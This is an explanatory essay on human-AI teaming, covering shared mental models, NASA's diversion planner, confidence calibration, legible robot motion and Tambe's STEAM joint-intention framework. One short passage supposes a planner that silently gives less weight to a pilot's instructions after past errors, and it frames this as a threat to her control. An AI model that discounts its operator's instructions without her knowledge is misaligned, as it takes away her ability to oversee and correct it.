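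- **Norms:** what members must do and may do, and who can give orders to whom.
- **Activities and equipment:** what an activity requires and achieves, and what someone can do with a piece of equipment.
- **Roles:** the goals, equipment, abilities and obligations that belong to a position such as searcher or medic.

Rules then update the statements as the work goes on. One of them deals with agreements, where A₁ and A₂ are two members, g is a goal and ∧ means "and":

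PROPOSES(A₁, A₂, g) ∧ ACCEPTS(A₂, A₁, g) → BELIEVES(A₁, GOAL(A₂, g)) ∧ BELIEVES(A₂, GOAL(A₂, g))

If a robot proposes that a medic treat a certain victim and the medic accepts, both believe that the medic has that goal, and the robot can plan to look after someone else. Under another rule, team members believe what a teammate tells them, because the framework assumes that teammates are truthful. As a result, mistaken information spreads through the team as quickly as correct information.

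Unlike people, robots can also share a model by keeping it in one common store. When people learn that a room has collapsed, each has to remember the fact, who else knows it, and perhaps who knows that the others know. Once one robot records the collapse in the store, all the robots have the information, and they only need to add which people haven't heard. The people aren't directly connected to the store, so the robots have to estimate people's mental states from what they say and do and, as in some adaptive systems, from physiological signals. As of 2017, parts of this design had run on robots, but nobody had built the whole of it.

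In 2020 Gervits and colleagues tested shared models in a simulated spacecraft with one person and several robots. According to *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates*, by Edgar, Aygun and colleagues, the team performed better and more efficiently when the robots had a shared model than when they didn't. With the shared model, the robots spread out better because each knew where the others had been, but they spoke to the person only when she asked them something.

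Edgar and colleagues tested whether robots with a shared model would do better if they volunteered what they knew. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and worked with two robots on a ship with three wings. Each wing was lined with 24 power tubes that gradually broke down, and a failing tube was lost for good unless the team repaired it within 90 seconds. Only the participant could switch a tube off and on, and only a robot could repair it. The participant also had to mark rock formations on a map in the central area whenever a distant rover reported them.

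All the robots used the same store, which recorded the time and author of each observation, message, question and answer. A robot checked the store, went to the wing that had gone longest without a patrol, and recorded the state of the tubes there. In some trials the robots were "reactive" and then moved on in silence. In others they were "active" and told the person how many tubes were failing and which was worst, unless the store showed that she had heard this recently. For example, if one robot had mentioned a tube 15 seconds before, the other said nothing, but after 35 seconds it would mention the tube again. In the remaining trials the robots were "proactive": they did the same as active robots and then asked whether to repair the worst tube. If she said yes, the robot went to the tube and waited for her to switch it off, reminding her if necessary.

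Each participant did one seven-minute trial with each kind of robot. The results cover 23 people, or 15 for pupil size.

| Average | Reactive | Active | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 21.4% | 25.3% | 36.0% |
| Final power of the ship | 27.0 | 33.1 | 41.4 |
| Time to repair a tube (seconds) | 183 | 178 | 162 |
| Change in pupil size | 6.67% | 1.77% | 1.59% |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 4.89 | 4.84 | 4.85 |

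The proactive robots did significantly better than the reactive ones on the first three measures. The active robots did not, so announcing the damage was not enough to make a clear difference. When a proactive robot offered to repair a particular tube, the person no longer had to remember the tube's name, choose a robot and give the order, by which time the robot might have left for another wing. Part of the benefit may come from the proactive robot staying where it was until she answered.

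Edgar and colleagues conclude from pupil size, which increases with mental effort, that robots that volunteered information lowered the person's workload. This conclusion deserves some caution because the participants reported no difference in workload. The published statistics also suggest that the analysis treated about 900 pupil readings from 15 people as if they were independent, which makes a result look more certain than it is. The finding on situation awareness is reassuring but also weak, because participants rated their own awareness afterwards and weren't tested during the trial on what they knew about the ship.

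The person kept control of the repairs in all three versions, since no tube could be repaired until she had switched it off. The proactive robot took over the initiative but left the decision to her. Its model of her was crude, however, because the robots assumed that she knew about a tube whenever the store showed that one of them had told her. If she was busy with the rover's report, she may have missed the message, and the store would then contain an error about her that both robots share.

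### Learning where an AI system errs

So far, the machine has needed a model of its partner. A person who accepts or rejects an AI system's advice also needs a model of the system, above all of where it goes wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They had online workers play a game of inspecting products with an AI system's help, and varied how the system's errors were distributed.

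A boundary is easier to learn if it can be described briefly. The guard from the earlier example can soon learn that the agent misses people in smoke, but she would struggle to learn that it misses people who wear grey, stand to the left of a door and face away from the camera. It also helps if the agent fails every time the condition holds, because occasional failures in smoke would give her confusing examples. The experiments supported this, so a slightly less accurate system may make a better partner if its mistakes follow a simple pattern. Displays of confidence can help with single cases, but only if the person learns how far to rely on the displays.

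What she has learned can also become false overnight. In a second paper from 2019, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues studied what happens when developers replace a system with a more accurate version. They measured the compatibility of an update like this:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

Suppose the guard's agent judges 100 images and gets all but the 20 smoky ones right. She accepts its verdict on the 80 clear images and checks the other 20 herself, and if she makes no mistakes, the pair get all 100 right. An update then teaches the agent to see through smoke but makes it miss people behind glass, who appear in 10 of the clear images. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The guard still checks the smoky images, which no longer need it, and trusts the agent on the clear ones, including the 10 with people behind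 glass, so the pair now get only 90 right. The agent still gets 70 of the 80 images it used to judge correctly right, so compatibility is 70/80, or 0.875.

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods do not produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a training penalty for errors that the old version did not make, which lets developers trade a little accuracy for compatibility, or the reverse. Developers could also tell the guard what has changed, if they know and can describe it briefly enough for her to use. Until she finds out, she can still veto any verdict, but she will use the veto on the wrong images.

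### What "shared" can mean between a person and a machine

Two robots with a common data store literally share a model because they read the same record, whereas two people share one in the sense that their separate models resemble or complement each other. A person and a machine have neither a common store nor models of the same kind. They may both be able to read a written record, such as a project file, but the file can go out of date and the person may understand it differently from the machine.

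A more useful test is whether the guard and the agent can predict each other. The guard should be able to say which images the agent will get wrong, and the agent should be able to estimate what she is trying to do and what she thinks has been agreed. Either may be able to do this without the other, and both abilities can be measured without asking whether a machine has a mind.

To measure the agent's half of a shared mental model, researchers need records of what people were thinking as they worked, but until recently they had mostly transcripts and results. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected such records from 25 pairs of people. In each pair, the Guide had a map showing a route, and the Follower had a map showing only the landmarks and had to draw the route from the Guide's text messages. The system interrupted them three times to ask what they were thinking. Immediately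 after the task, they labelled each of their actions, 2,987 across all the pairs, with their view of the team's goal, their reading of the partner's intent and their own reason for acting. Labels chosen afterwards can make thoughts look more orderly than they were, though participants had screenshots and their earlier answers to help them remember.

In 13 of the pairs, the Guide could watch the Follower draw. In the larger part of the data, which Chen and colleagues set aside for training models, participants in these pairs judged that their partner understood them and was aligned with them at 66% of actions on average, compared with 49% in the pairs without the live view. But their routes were no more accurate, with a 65% match to the correct route compared with 67% in the other pairs. With so few pairs this is only suggestive, but it resembles the case of the pilot and the photographer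 who agreed and were both wrong.

Chen and colleagues then asked language models to predict the labels for a participant's next action from the history of the session, including the earlier labels. The four general-purpose models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, correctly predicted Followers' readings of their partner 67% to 76% of the time. A model that always guessed "understood and aligned" would have come close to this, because that label made up about 65% of Followers' readings in an average test session. The models correctly predicted Guides' readings of their partner 34% to 58% of the time. They did worst on Guides' reasons for their own actions, at 23% to 32%.

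Like someone directing an agent, the Guide knows the aim and writes instructions for another party to carry out. If the comparison holds, the models were weakest at interpreting the person an agent would work for. It may not hold, because both partners here were people, and the drone crews gave more suggestions to a pilot they believed to be synthetic. Giving a model the participants' own labels only slightly improved its predictions of behaviour. GPT-5.5's score for predicting the type of the Follower's next action rose from 56% to 58% when the Guide had the live view, and from 59% to 61% when she did not.

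Better predictions of the person would make an agent more helpful, but they alone would not give her more control. A robot could model a tired operator well enough to take tasks off her at the right moments while she had no idea how it chose them. To overrule it sensibly, she has to be able to predict what it will do.

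## Signalling confidence and intent: choosing a diversion airport

Experience with a system helps a person predict it, but an urgent decision may depend on facts she can't see. Suppose a passenger on an airliner over the western United States falls critically ill. Planning software recommends landing at Cheyenne, although Denver is closer, and displays only the airport's name. The pilot can't tell whether there is a good reason to choose Cheyenne or the software has made a mistake, so she can only follow the recommendation or ignore it.

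The example comes from NASA's research on diversions. The software ranked Cheyenne first because its trauma centre was three nautical miles from the airport, closer than Denver's. To judge the recommendation, the pilot needs to know the software's goal, which airports it compared, why it ranked them in that order and how likely the ranking is to be right. The pilot also has information that the software lacks. The passenger may be getting worse, which would make landing soon more important than landing near a trauma centre, and the doctor on board may be only fairly sure of the diagnosis. A two-way interface has to pass her knowledge, priorities and confidence back to the software.

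### A planner with adjustable weights

NASA encountered this problem while studying whether airliners could fly with one pilot instead of two, supported by automation and someone on the ground. In *Human-Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues summarise six experiments from this work. In the fourth, five dispatchers and five pilots found the planner useful, but one of them complained, "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing", and relied on personal judgement instead. For the fifth experiment, the researchers built the interface around three principles: the automation should show its reasons, information should pass in both directions, and the person should direct the work.

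The planner scores each airport on factors such as risk, fuel, arrival time, distance and medical care, and combines the scores using weights. The operator starts the planner by calling a play, as in RoboFlag. The play for a medical emergency gives extra weight to medical care and arrival time. The new interface listed the factors in a table, in familiar units such as nautical miles, with sliders for the weights above it. The operator could move a slider, run the search again and see how the ranking changed.

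In a simplified example with invented scores, Cheyenne gets 0.9 for medical care and 0.6 for arrival time, and Denver gets 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.6 on medical care and 0.4 on arrival time, Cheyenne wins by 0.78 to 0.66. If the operator hears that the passenger's condition is worsening and changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, Denver wins by 0.78 to 0.69.

Four dispatchers and two pilots tried this interface at a simulated ground station, as Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. After three and a half hours of training, each looked after up to 30 aircraft in two 50-minute sessions, with about six diversions per session. In one session they had the table, the sliders and an electronic checklist that marked each step as theirs or the automation's. In the other they had the planner's ranked list of airports and a paper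 checklist. Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, timed the same six people and recorded where they looked.

| Average | Full interface | Ranked list only |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that their own choice of airport was appropriate (1 to 9) | 7.83 | 6.33 |
| Recommendations acceptable (1 to 9) | 6.67 | 5.33 |
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation (1 to 9) | 5.67 | 5.17 |
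| Time per change of flight plan (seconds) | 101 | 64 |
| Part of that time spent looking at the planner (seconds) | 54 | 28 |
| Part of that time spent looking at instruments, charts and other displays (seconds) | 10 | 16 |

All six preferred the full interface and reported a lower workload with it. The differences in confidence, total time and time spent on the planner were statistically significant, but the other three differences were not. Five of the six used the sliders to change the weight on distance when a fire broke out in a lavatory, but only one changed any weights in the medical emergency.

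The operators became more confident, but these results do not show whether they chose better airports. Strybel and colleagues raise this question because the operators took 37 seconds longer over each change, a long time with a fire on board. The operators may also have looked less at the other displays, which they could have used to check the planner. The two accounts of the test also describe the comparison differently. According to Brandt and colleagues, a window on the map gave some of the planner's reasons in both sessions, whereas Strybel and colleagues show those reasons only in the full version.

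In the sixth experiment, twelve airline pilots used the tools on a tablet in a flight simulator. They again preferred the full interface, but it made no difference to their ratings of workload, trust or situation awareness. The abstract of Battiste and colleagues' paper reports a reduced workload, which fits the pilots' comments better than their ratings. A separate analysis of the same flights found that five of the twelve never moved the sliders and two more moved them in only one scenario. In the most severe emergencies, four pilots took the planner's first choice when they had the full interface, compared with six when they saw only the list of airports. Perhaps the reasons helped some of them spot a poor recommendation, but there were too few pilots to tell.

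The sliders let the pilot convey little beyond her priorities. If she knows that the trauma centre in Cheyenne has just closed, she can choose Denver, but she can't correct the planner's facts, so the planner will recommend Cheyenne again to the next aircraft. She also can't enter how sure she is. A later project, HAIKU, is developing a diversion assistant that tries to let it and the pilot communicate more. As dos Reis (2024) describes it, they exchange "operational intentions", a shared vocabulary for what each is trying to achieve.

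In NASA's design, the operator kept the final decision because the planner could not carry out its own recommendations. By 2021, NASA's Jay Shively was listing meaningful human control as a separate principle, alongside transparency and two-way communication, in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*.

### What an agent should disclose

A planner could display far more than anyone has time to read. In 2014, Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed sorting this information into three levels, in what they called the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. The first level covers the agent's current state, goals and plan, here "divert to Cheyenne". The second covers its reasoning and constraints, such as the weight it gives to medical care. The third covers its predictions and their uncertainty, including when the aircraft will land, how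 much fuel it will have left, and how likely the weather is to close the airport first.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews experiments based on the model. In one, participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while monitoring a robot that carried an infantry squad's supplies. Each participant used four displays. The first showed only level 1, the second added the robot's main reason for its current action, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

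People understood the robot's reasoning and predicted what would happen to it next better with the third display than with the second. The choice of display accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation in how well they understood the robot and about 10% of the variation in their trust, which was highest with the third display. Their workload did not differ between displays. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

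More trust in an agent is an improvement only if the agent is reliable. In a 2016 experiment, Mercado and colleagues therefore measured how well participants accepted an agent's good plans for a group of unmanned vehicles and rejected its bad ones. Participants did this best when all three levels were displayed, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with uncertainty as a separate step. Performance was again best with the fullest display, but participants took longer, as NASA's operators had.

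More detail can also do harm. In another experiment from the same review, an agent recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. When it gave a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", people chose better routes and were less inclined to accept its suggestions unthinkingly. When it added the age of the report, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour", people did about as badly as those given no reason, but reported more trust than those given the short version. The likely cause is that an hour-old report is hard to interpret, because the fog could have cleared or thickened since.

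Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, point out that these experiments were limited because no decision affected the next one. In a real mission the situation and the partners' roles keep changing, so the agent has to keep up with the person as well. The extended version of the model therefore applies all three levels to both partners. Each shares its goals, reasoning and predictions, and keeps the other informed about its part of a shared task.

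The partners are unequal in this version because the person can change the agent's reasoning, while the agent can only inform her decisions. Suppose the agent sends a ground robot to watch a bridge and the robot falls behind schedule. The person can give more weight to timeliness and have the agent plan again, or she can propose sending a drone and have the agent work out the consequences. When the review appeared, this kind of intervention was still a proposal, and the experiments had tested only what the agent should show her.

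### Combining two judgements

Sometimes the partners have no time to go through each other's reasons, and have only two stated confidences to reconcile. Suppose the pilot is 70% sure that Denver is the better choice, and the planner gives 80% for Cheyenne. To combine these figures, assume that one of the two airports is the better one, that both were equally likely to be before anyone looked at the evidence, and that the pilot's evidence is independent of the planner's. The odds can then be multiplied:

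odds for Cheyenne = (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 are a probability of about 63%, so the pair should go to Cheyenne. But suppose that when the planner has given 80% in the past, it has been right only 65% of the time:

odds for Cheyenne = (0.65 / 0.35) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 0.80

Cheyenne's probability is now about 44% and Denver's about 56%, so Denver is the better choice. The airports and both partners' evidence are unchanged, so the planner's poor calibration alone would have sent the aircraft to the wrong place. The pilot's calibration matters just as much. If she is cautious and her 70% judgements turn out right 85% of the time, Denver is the better choice, at about 59%, even if the planner's 80% is accurate.

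To measure calibration, researchers group a system's judgements by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a planner's confidence is 80% in 100 cases and it is right in 65 of them. The gap is 15 points. If its confidence is 60% in another 50 cases and it is right in 30, the gap is zero. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases, is called the expected calibration error, and here it is 10 points. Calibration is hard to measure for diversions because each flight lands at only one of the candidate airports, so researchers can't observe whether another would have been better.

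A useful confidence signal must also be higher when the system is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call discrimination. Good calibration does not guarantee this. A planner that is right three times in four could print "75%" beside every recommendation and be perfectly calibrated, but the pilot would not know which recommendations to doubt.

The assumption of independence is easy to break. If the pilot gives 70% for Cheyenne and the planner gives 80%, the same calculation makes Cheyenne 90% likely. But if both rely on the same weather report, the calculation counts that report twice, and the report may be wrong.

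### How people read confidence, and how it changes theirs

Language models can state their confidence in ordinary sentences, which give the reader more information than a percentage but also more ways to be misled. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared a model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers, with people's confidence in the answer after reading the model's explanation. People overestimated how reliable the answers were, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate.

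The gap narrowed when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that uncertain answers were worded as uncertain. A model can therefore have usable information about its own reliability that its default wording doesn't convey. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and their calibration is a poor guide to that of current models. The effect of length is probably more durable, since it concerns the readers. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) still counts it as a problem that users take fluent answers and confidence signals as evidence of correctness, although such signals are difficult to calibrate from one task to another.

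The confidence that an AI system displays can also change how confident people are in their own judgements. Li, Yang and colleagues found in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) that people's self-confidence moved towards the system's displayed confidence, and that this persisted after the system was no longer involved. The effect was weaker when people learned straight away whether they had been right.

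This distorts the calculation about the airports. Suppose the pilot starts at 70% for Denver, sees the planner's 80% for Cheyenne, and drops to 60% before anyone asks her. Multiplying the odds now gives Cheyenne about 73% instead of 63%, because the planner's opinion is counted twice, once directly and once through her. A simple precaution is to record her judgement before she sees the planner's, though this takes time in an emergency.

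To make sensible use of what the pilot tells it, the planner also needs an estimate of her reliability. In *A Unified Bi-Directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021) treat trust as the probability that a partner's ability exceeds what a task demands. The robot keeps a range of possible values for the person's ability and adjusts it as she succeeds or fails. If the range runs from 0.4 to 0.9, with every value equally likely, and a task demands 0.6, the robot's trust in her for that task is 0.6, because three-fifths of the range lies above the demand. They checked the model against people's trust ratings in an online experiment with 284 participants, but tested the robot's trust in people only in simulation.

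A robot can use such an estimate to decide whom to ask or which task to offer. Using it to decide whether to follow an instruction would be riskier. A planner that had recorded two poor choices by a pilot could give her instruction less weight when she had information it lacked, and she would have no obvious way to find out. To stay in control, she needs to be able to see the estimate and dispute it.

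### Showing intent through movement

People often don't announce what they are about to do, because their partner can see it. In the first of NASA's six experiments, Battiste and colleagues had ten two-pilot crews fly diversions both side by side and from separate rooms. When separated, the pilots became unsure who was flying the aircraft, whether the other one was entering an altitude, and whether a step was already complete. In one cockpit, each would have seen the other's hand move. The researchers added indicators of who was responsible for what, and in the second experiment crews with these indicators discussed the decision more and responded to each other more readily.

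A robot's movements can serve the same purpose if its designers choose them with an observer in mind. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, distinguishes two properties that designers had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it is what someone who knows the goal would expect, which is usually the most efficient path. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work out what it is early in the movement.

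A robot might reach for one of two bottles that stand 20 centimetres apart on the far side of a table. If its hand goes straight to the right-hand bottle, an onlooker can't be sure for some time which one it is heading for. Swinging out to the right first makes the path longer but lets her tell almost at once.

Dragan and her co-authors assume that the onlooker expects efficient movement and so finds a goal less plausible the more of a detour the path so far would be on the way to it. In symbols:

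P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost of the path if that is the goal)

The extra cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest possible cost of finishing from there, minus the lowest possible cost of the whole path from the start. A path's legibility score is the average probability that the onlooker gives to the true goal during the movement, with early moments counting for more.

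As an example with invented numbers, suppose the hand starts 40 centimetres back from the line of bottles, midway between them, and each 3 centimetres of detour halves a goal's plausibility. Halfway along the straight path to the right-hand bottle, the hand is 5 centimetres right of centre. Reaching the left-hand bottle by that route would involve a detour of 4.4 centimetres, so the onlooker gives the right-hand bottle a probability of about 73%. If the hand swings out to 12 centimetres right of centre instead, she gives it about 90%, though the whole path is only about 2 centimetres longer.

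People who watched videos of legible and predictable motion identified the goal sooner from the legible motion. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues later had people prepare tea orders with a robot, and reported in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015) that the work went more smoothly with legible motion than with merely predictable motion. Legible motion exaggerates the robot's path, but a hand that swings too far out may seem to be heading for something else, and the detour wastes time if the partner already knows the goal.

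Signalling intent early gives the person in charge time to intervene. Someone who can tell halfway through a robot's reach that it has chosen the wrong bottle can stop it before its fingers close. An aircraft's automation has fewer movements to show, but it can give pilots the same chance by displaying a proposed route on the map before flying any of it.

### Does the pair beat its better member?

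This signalling is supposed to help two partners do better together than either could alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is the largest test of whether they do. It combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results that each compare people alone, AI systems alone, and the two together.

The pairs did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as classifying an image. The pairs did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Adding the AI system tended to help when the person was the better of the two, but adding the person tended to hurt when the AI system was better. Displaying the system's confidence or explaining its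 answers made no significant difference.

An example shows why the pair struggles to do better than the machine alone. Suppose a person is right in 70 cases out of 100 and a machine in 80, each case has two options, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right in 56 cases and both wrong in 6, so they disagree in 38. The machine is right in 24 of these and the person in 14. Always following the machine gets 80 cases right. To beat that, the pair must settle more than 24 of the 38 disagreements correctly, which requires some way to tell which ones the machine got wrong. Its average accuracy doesn't identify them. The pair needs confidence signals that separate right answers from wrong ones, or a person who has learned where the machine errs.

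Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis had a person look at an AI system's answer and then give the final one. Only three divided a task into parts beforehand and gave some to the person and others to the machine. The meta-analysis is therefore a warning about people reviewing AI answers more than about teamwork in general. The AI systems are also several generations old. Stronger ones may produce better work with a person than these did, but if they are usually better than the person alone, the results give a reason to expect more losses.

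Chen and colleagues take over the demanding standard of beating the better member, which they call complementarity, and apply it to a collaboration as it unfolds. In slightly simplified notation, with r for the value of what happens at a given step:

r(person and machine, given the history) > max[ r(person alone, given the history), r(machine alone, given the history) ]

The history matters because a step that pleases the user now can make later steps worse. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a programmer who gets smooth, confident suggestions from a coding assistant may stop checking them. If the assistant admits doubt or asks a question, she may like it less then but end up with better code. Chen and colleagues therefore want developers to train AI systems for the value of the whole interaction, whereas the usual methods reward single answers that people prefer. The proposal draws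 on a workshop of 70 researchers in September 2025, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences.

The formula is a target and not yet a method, because someone has to decide what r contains and estimate what each partner would have achieved alone from the same point. If r counts only the accuracy of the outcome, the formula favours leaving out a pilot who makes a very good planner slightly worse, even though she may be the only one on board who can question the planner's goal and answer for the choice afterwards. Chen and colleagues include appropriate human oversight among the results that matter in programming, and a version for aircraft would have to specify how much accuracy that oversight is worth.

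## Commitment to a joint plan: the simulated helicopter company

A robot hand swinging towards one of two bottles shows the robot's current target, but the robot may still switch to the other. A partner who plans around an action needs some assurance that it will happen, or that she will hear if it won't. In 1995 and 1996, the computer scientist Milind Tambe and his colleagues saw what happens without such assurance when they ran a company of simulated attack helicopters.

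Each of up to eight helicopters had a software agent as its pilot. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), describes a typical mission on the military training simulator they used. The commander sends out orders, the company flies to a holding point, and one or two scouts go ahead to check the battle position. When the scouts report back, the others come forward, attack from cover and fly home together. Every agent had a plan for its own actions, and programmers had added rules for particular moments of coordination, such as one that made a scout report when it had finished. These rules were enough for two or three helicopters. As the company grew and the missions became more complex, it broke down in ways nobody had foreseen:

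- The commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, leaving the others at the battle position.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
- One agent processed its orders before the others and flew off towards the battle by itself.
- One agent destroyed an enemy vehicle on the way but told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour around it.
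- Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, and the company failed to conclude that the mission was over.

Tambe's group first responded by writing more rules. But they could write a rule only after seeing the failure, and new failures kept appearing as the missions grew. The rules would also have been useless to a team that wasn't flying helicopters. In addition, the agents' programs didn't represent which activities belonged to the team. Each program treated fighting the enemy as its own agent's activity, so when the commander stopped fighting, nothing in the commander's program indicated that the others needed to know.

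### The joint persistent goal

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had already worked out what was missing. In their example, drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by means of road signs, but they aren't a team. Drivers in a convoy are, because they share a goal and have obligations to one another. Cohen and Levesque called the underlying commitment a joint persistent goal. As Tambe sets it out, a team has a joint persistent goal to achieve p, for a reason q, if three conditions hold:

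1. The members mutually believe that p is currently false.
2. They mutually know that they all want p to become true.
3. They mutually believe that, until they mutually know p to be achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they will mutually believe that each of them holds p as a "weak goal".

Mutual belief means that everyone believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. The goal becomes irrelevant if q stops being true. A member holds p as a weak goal if either it believes p is false and wants it to become true, which is the normal case, or it has privately discovered that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and has committed itself to making this discovery a mutual belief.

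The duty to tell the others follows from the third condition. Suppose p is the completion of the attack, and the commander discovers that the attack cannot succeed. It can no longer pursue p in the normal way, but the others don't know this yet. The joint goal therefore still requires it to hold p as a weak goal, which it can now do only by committing itself to informing them. If it flies home without radioing them, it violates the commitment. A joint intention is this joint commitment to complete an action, together with the members' mutual belief that they are carrying it out.

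The condition q can give a person authority over the team. If q is "headquarters wants this attack", an order to call off the attack makes the goal irrelevant. However, a helicopter that hasn't heard the order stays committed, so the persistence that makes the team dependable also delays its response to new orders. Any agent that hears the order has a duty to pass it on.

Members also need a way to enter the commitment together. One sends a request, and each of the others confirms or refuses. The joint goal exists only once all have confirmed, a rule that would have kept the eager pilot on the ground. Even before then, those who have requested or confirmed must report anything that makes the goal pointless and resend messages that didn't get through.

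Unreliable radios make it hard to establish mutual belief. If messages can get lost, the sender needs an acknowledgement, the receiver then needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and further messages never make the belief fully mutual. In Tambe's program, the leader just repeats a request until it gets an answer, and Tambe leaves the general problem open.

### SharedPlans and Bratman's conditions

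Team members who share a goal can still pursue it in ways that cancel each other out. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans therefore describes the plan as well as the goal. In a full SharedPlan, the members mutually believe that they all intend the group to do the action, and they agree on a recipe, or set of steps. For each step, some member or subgroup has a complete plan. The others must believe that this plan exists and intend it to succeed, but they don't have to know its details. Teams usually have only a partial SharedPlan, in which some steps are undecided or nobody has taken on a task yet, and they talk partly to fill these gaps.

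Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, a scout reports because a team activity has ended. Under the SharedPlans theory, it has to work out that it should report because it intends the company to advance, and the company can't advance without knowing that the scouting is finished. This takes more reasoning, but the same reasoning also leads the scout to send the enemy's coordinates, which the others need to choose their firing positions. A duty to report that an activity has ended doesn't cover the coordinates.

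The philosopher Michael Bratman asks what distinguishes people who act together from people who merely act side by side. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, restates his 1992 account of shared cooperative activity as five conditions. Each participant intends that they do the activity together, and each one's plan works through the other's contribution. They adjust to each other as they go, each stays committed as long as the other does, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

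Yao's conditions include something that a joint persistent goal leaves out, since two pilots could share such a goal without ever adjusting their speed to each other. But the conditions don't specify what a participant who learns that the activity has become pointless must do for the other. Cohen and Levesque's definition is easier to program because it determines when a participant must send a message.

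### How STEAM keeps a team together

Tambe built these ideas into a program called STEAM ("a Shell for Teamwork"), which his group later built on in the Electric Elves, a team of office assistants. STEAM consists of 283 general rules that run on Soar, an existing software architecture for agents. Soar agents act by choosing operators, which are small plans with rules for starting, carrying out and ending them. STEAM adds team operators, which represent what the team is doing.

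Before the agents carry out a team operator, they exchange requests and confirmations. Each agent also keeps its own copy of a "team state", which records what the team mutually believes, and a team operator can end only through a change to that record. If an agent notices something that should end the operator and isn't in the record, the agent broadcasts it. Joint intentions form a hierarchy, from the whole mission down to an attack or a scouting trip. When an intention involves only a subteam, only its members have to commit to it and stay informed.

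If one simulated pilot sees enemy tanks on the way home, it broadcasts a message to the team rather than turning away on its own. The message ends the team's current flight plan, names evasion as the next activity, and gives the tanks' position and direction. It includes the position because the designers have specified that evasion depends on it, an idea that resembles the reasoning in SharedPlans.

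STEAM also has to deal with members that can't send a message. Designers specify how a team operator depends on the members' roles, using three relationships:

- **All roles are necessary.** The company can wait for the battle position to be scouted only if both the scouts and the waiting helicopters do their part.
- **Any one role is enough.** An attack can continue while at least one helicopter can still fight.
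- **One role depends on another.** In formation flight, every pilot depends on the lead helicopter.

Designers can combine these. For example, the expression (A or B) and C means that the team can lose A or B but not both, and cannot lose C. When the only scout crashes, the others see that it is gone and infer that the scouting has failed.

The team then starts a joint activity called repair. The agents look for a member or subteam able to fill the missing role, and rule out any whose present role is just as critical. The substitute announces the change to everyone and drops its old duties. For instance, when the orders name no scouts, the leader of a capable subteam volunteers it for the job. If nobody can take over, the team abandons the mission together.

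The agents can't negotiate, so a subordinate follows the leader's choice of activity even when it disagrees. This is convenient in a simulated company, but a person in the subordinate's position would want a way to object.

### When a message is worth sending

If every agent announced the start and end of every team activity, the radio would be busy all the time, and an enemy might be listening. STEAM therefore weighs the cost of a message against the cost of silence. Let B be the benefit to the team of ending an activity properly, C the cost of a message, τ the probability that the others don't already know the news, and M the cost of the miscoordination that follows if they don't. The expected values are:

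value of sending = B − C

value of silence = B − τ × M

An agent should therefore send the message only if τ × M > C. Tambe's program uses only the values low, medium and high, so the numbers in this table are invented. The last two columns show the decision when C is 1 and when C is 8, as it might be if the enemy is close.

| News | τ | M | τ × M | Send at cost 1? | Send at cost 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
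| Waypoint reached, clear weather | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | No | No |
| Waypoint reached, poor visibility | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Enemy tanks on the route | 0.1 | 200 | 20 | Yes | Yes |

The others have probably seen the tanks too, but the agent still reports them because the cost of being wrong is so high.

An agent may also be unsure whether the news should end the activity at all. Let δ be the probability that it should, and N the nuisance of a false alarm. The agent announces the end of the activity only if:

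δ × τ × M > C + (1 − δ) × N

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the tanks are a real threat. Sending a message carries a penalty of 1, a false alarm 10, and silence about a real threat 20. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 20 = 6 for silence and 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 for the announcement, so the agent shouldn't make the announcement. But STEAM also has a weaker message, which warns of a possible threat without ending the joint plan. It carries no false-alarm penalty but helps the team less. If this reduces the benefit by 2, the warning has a total penalty of 3 and is the best choice.

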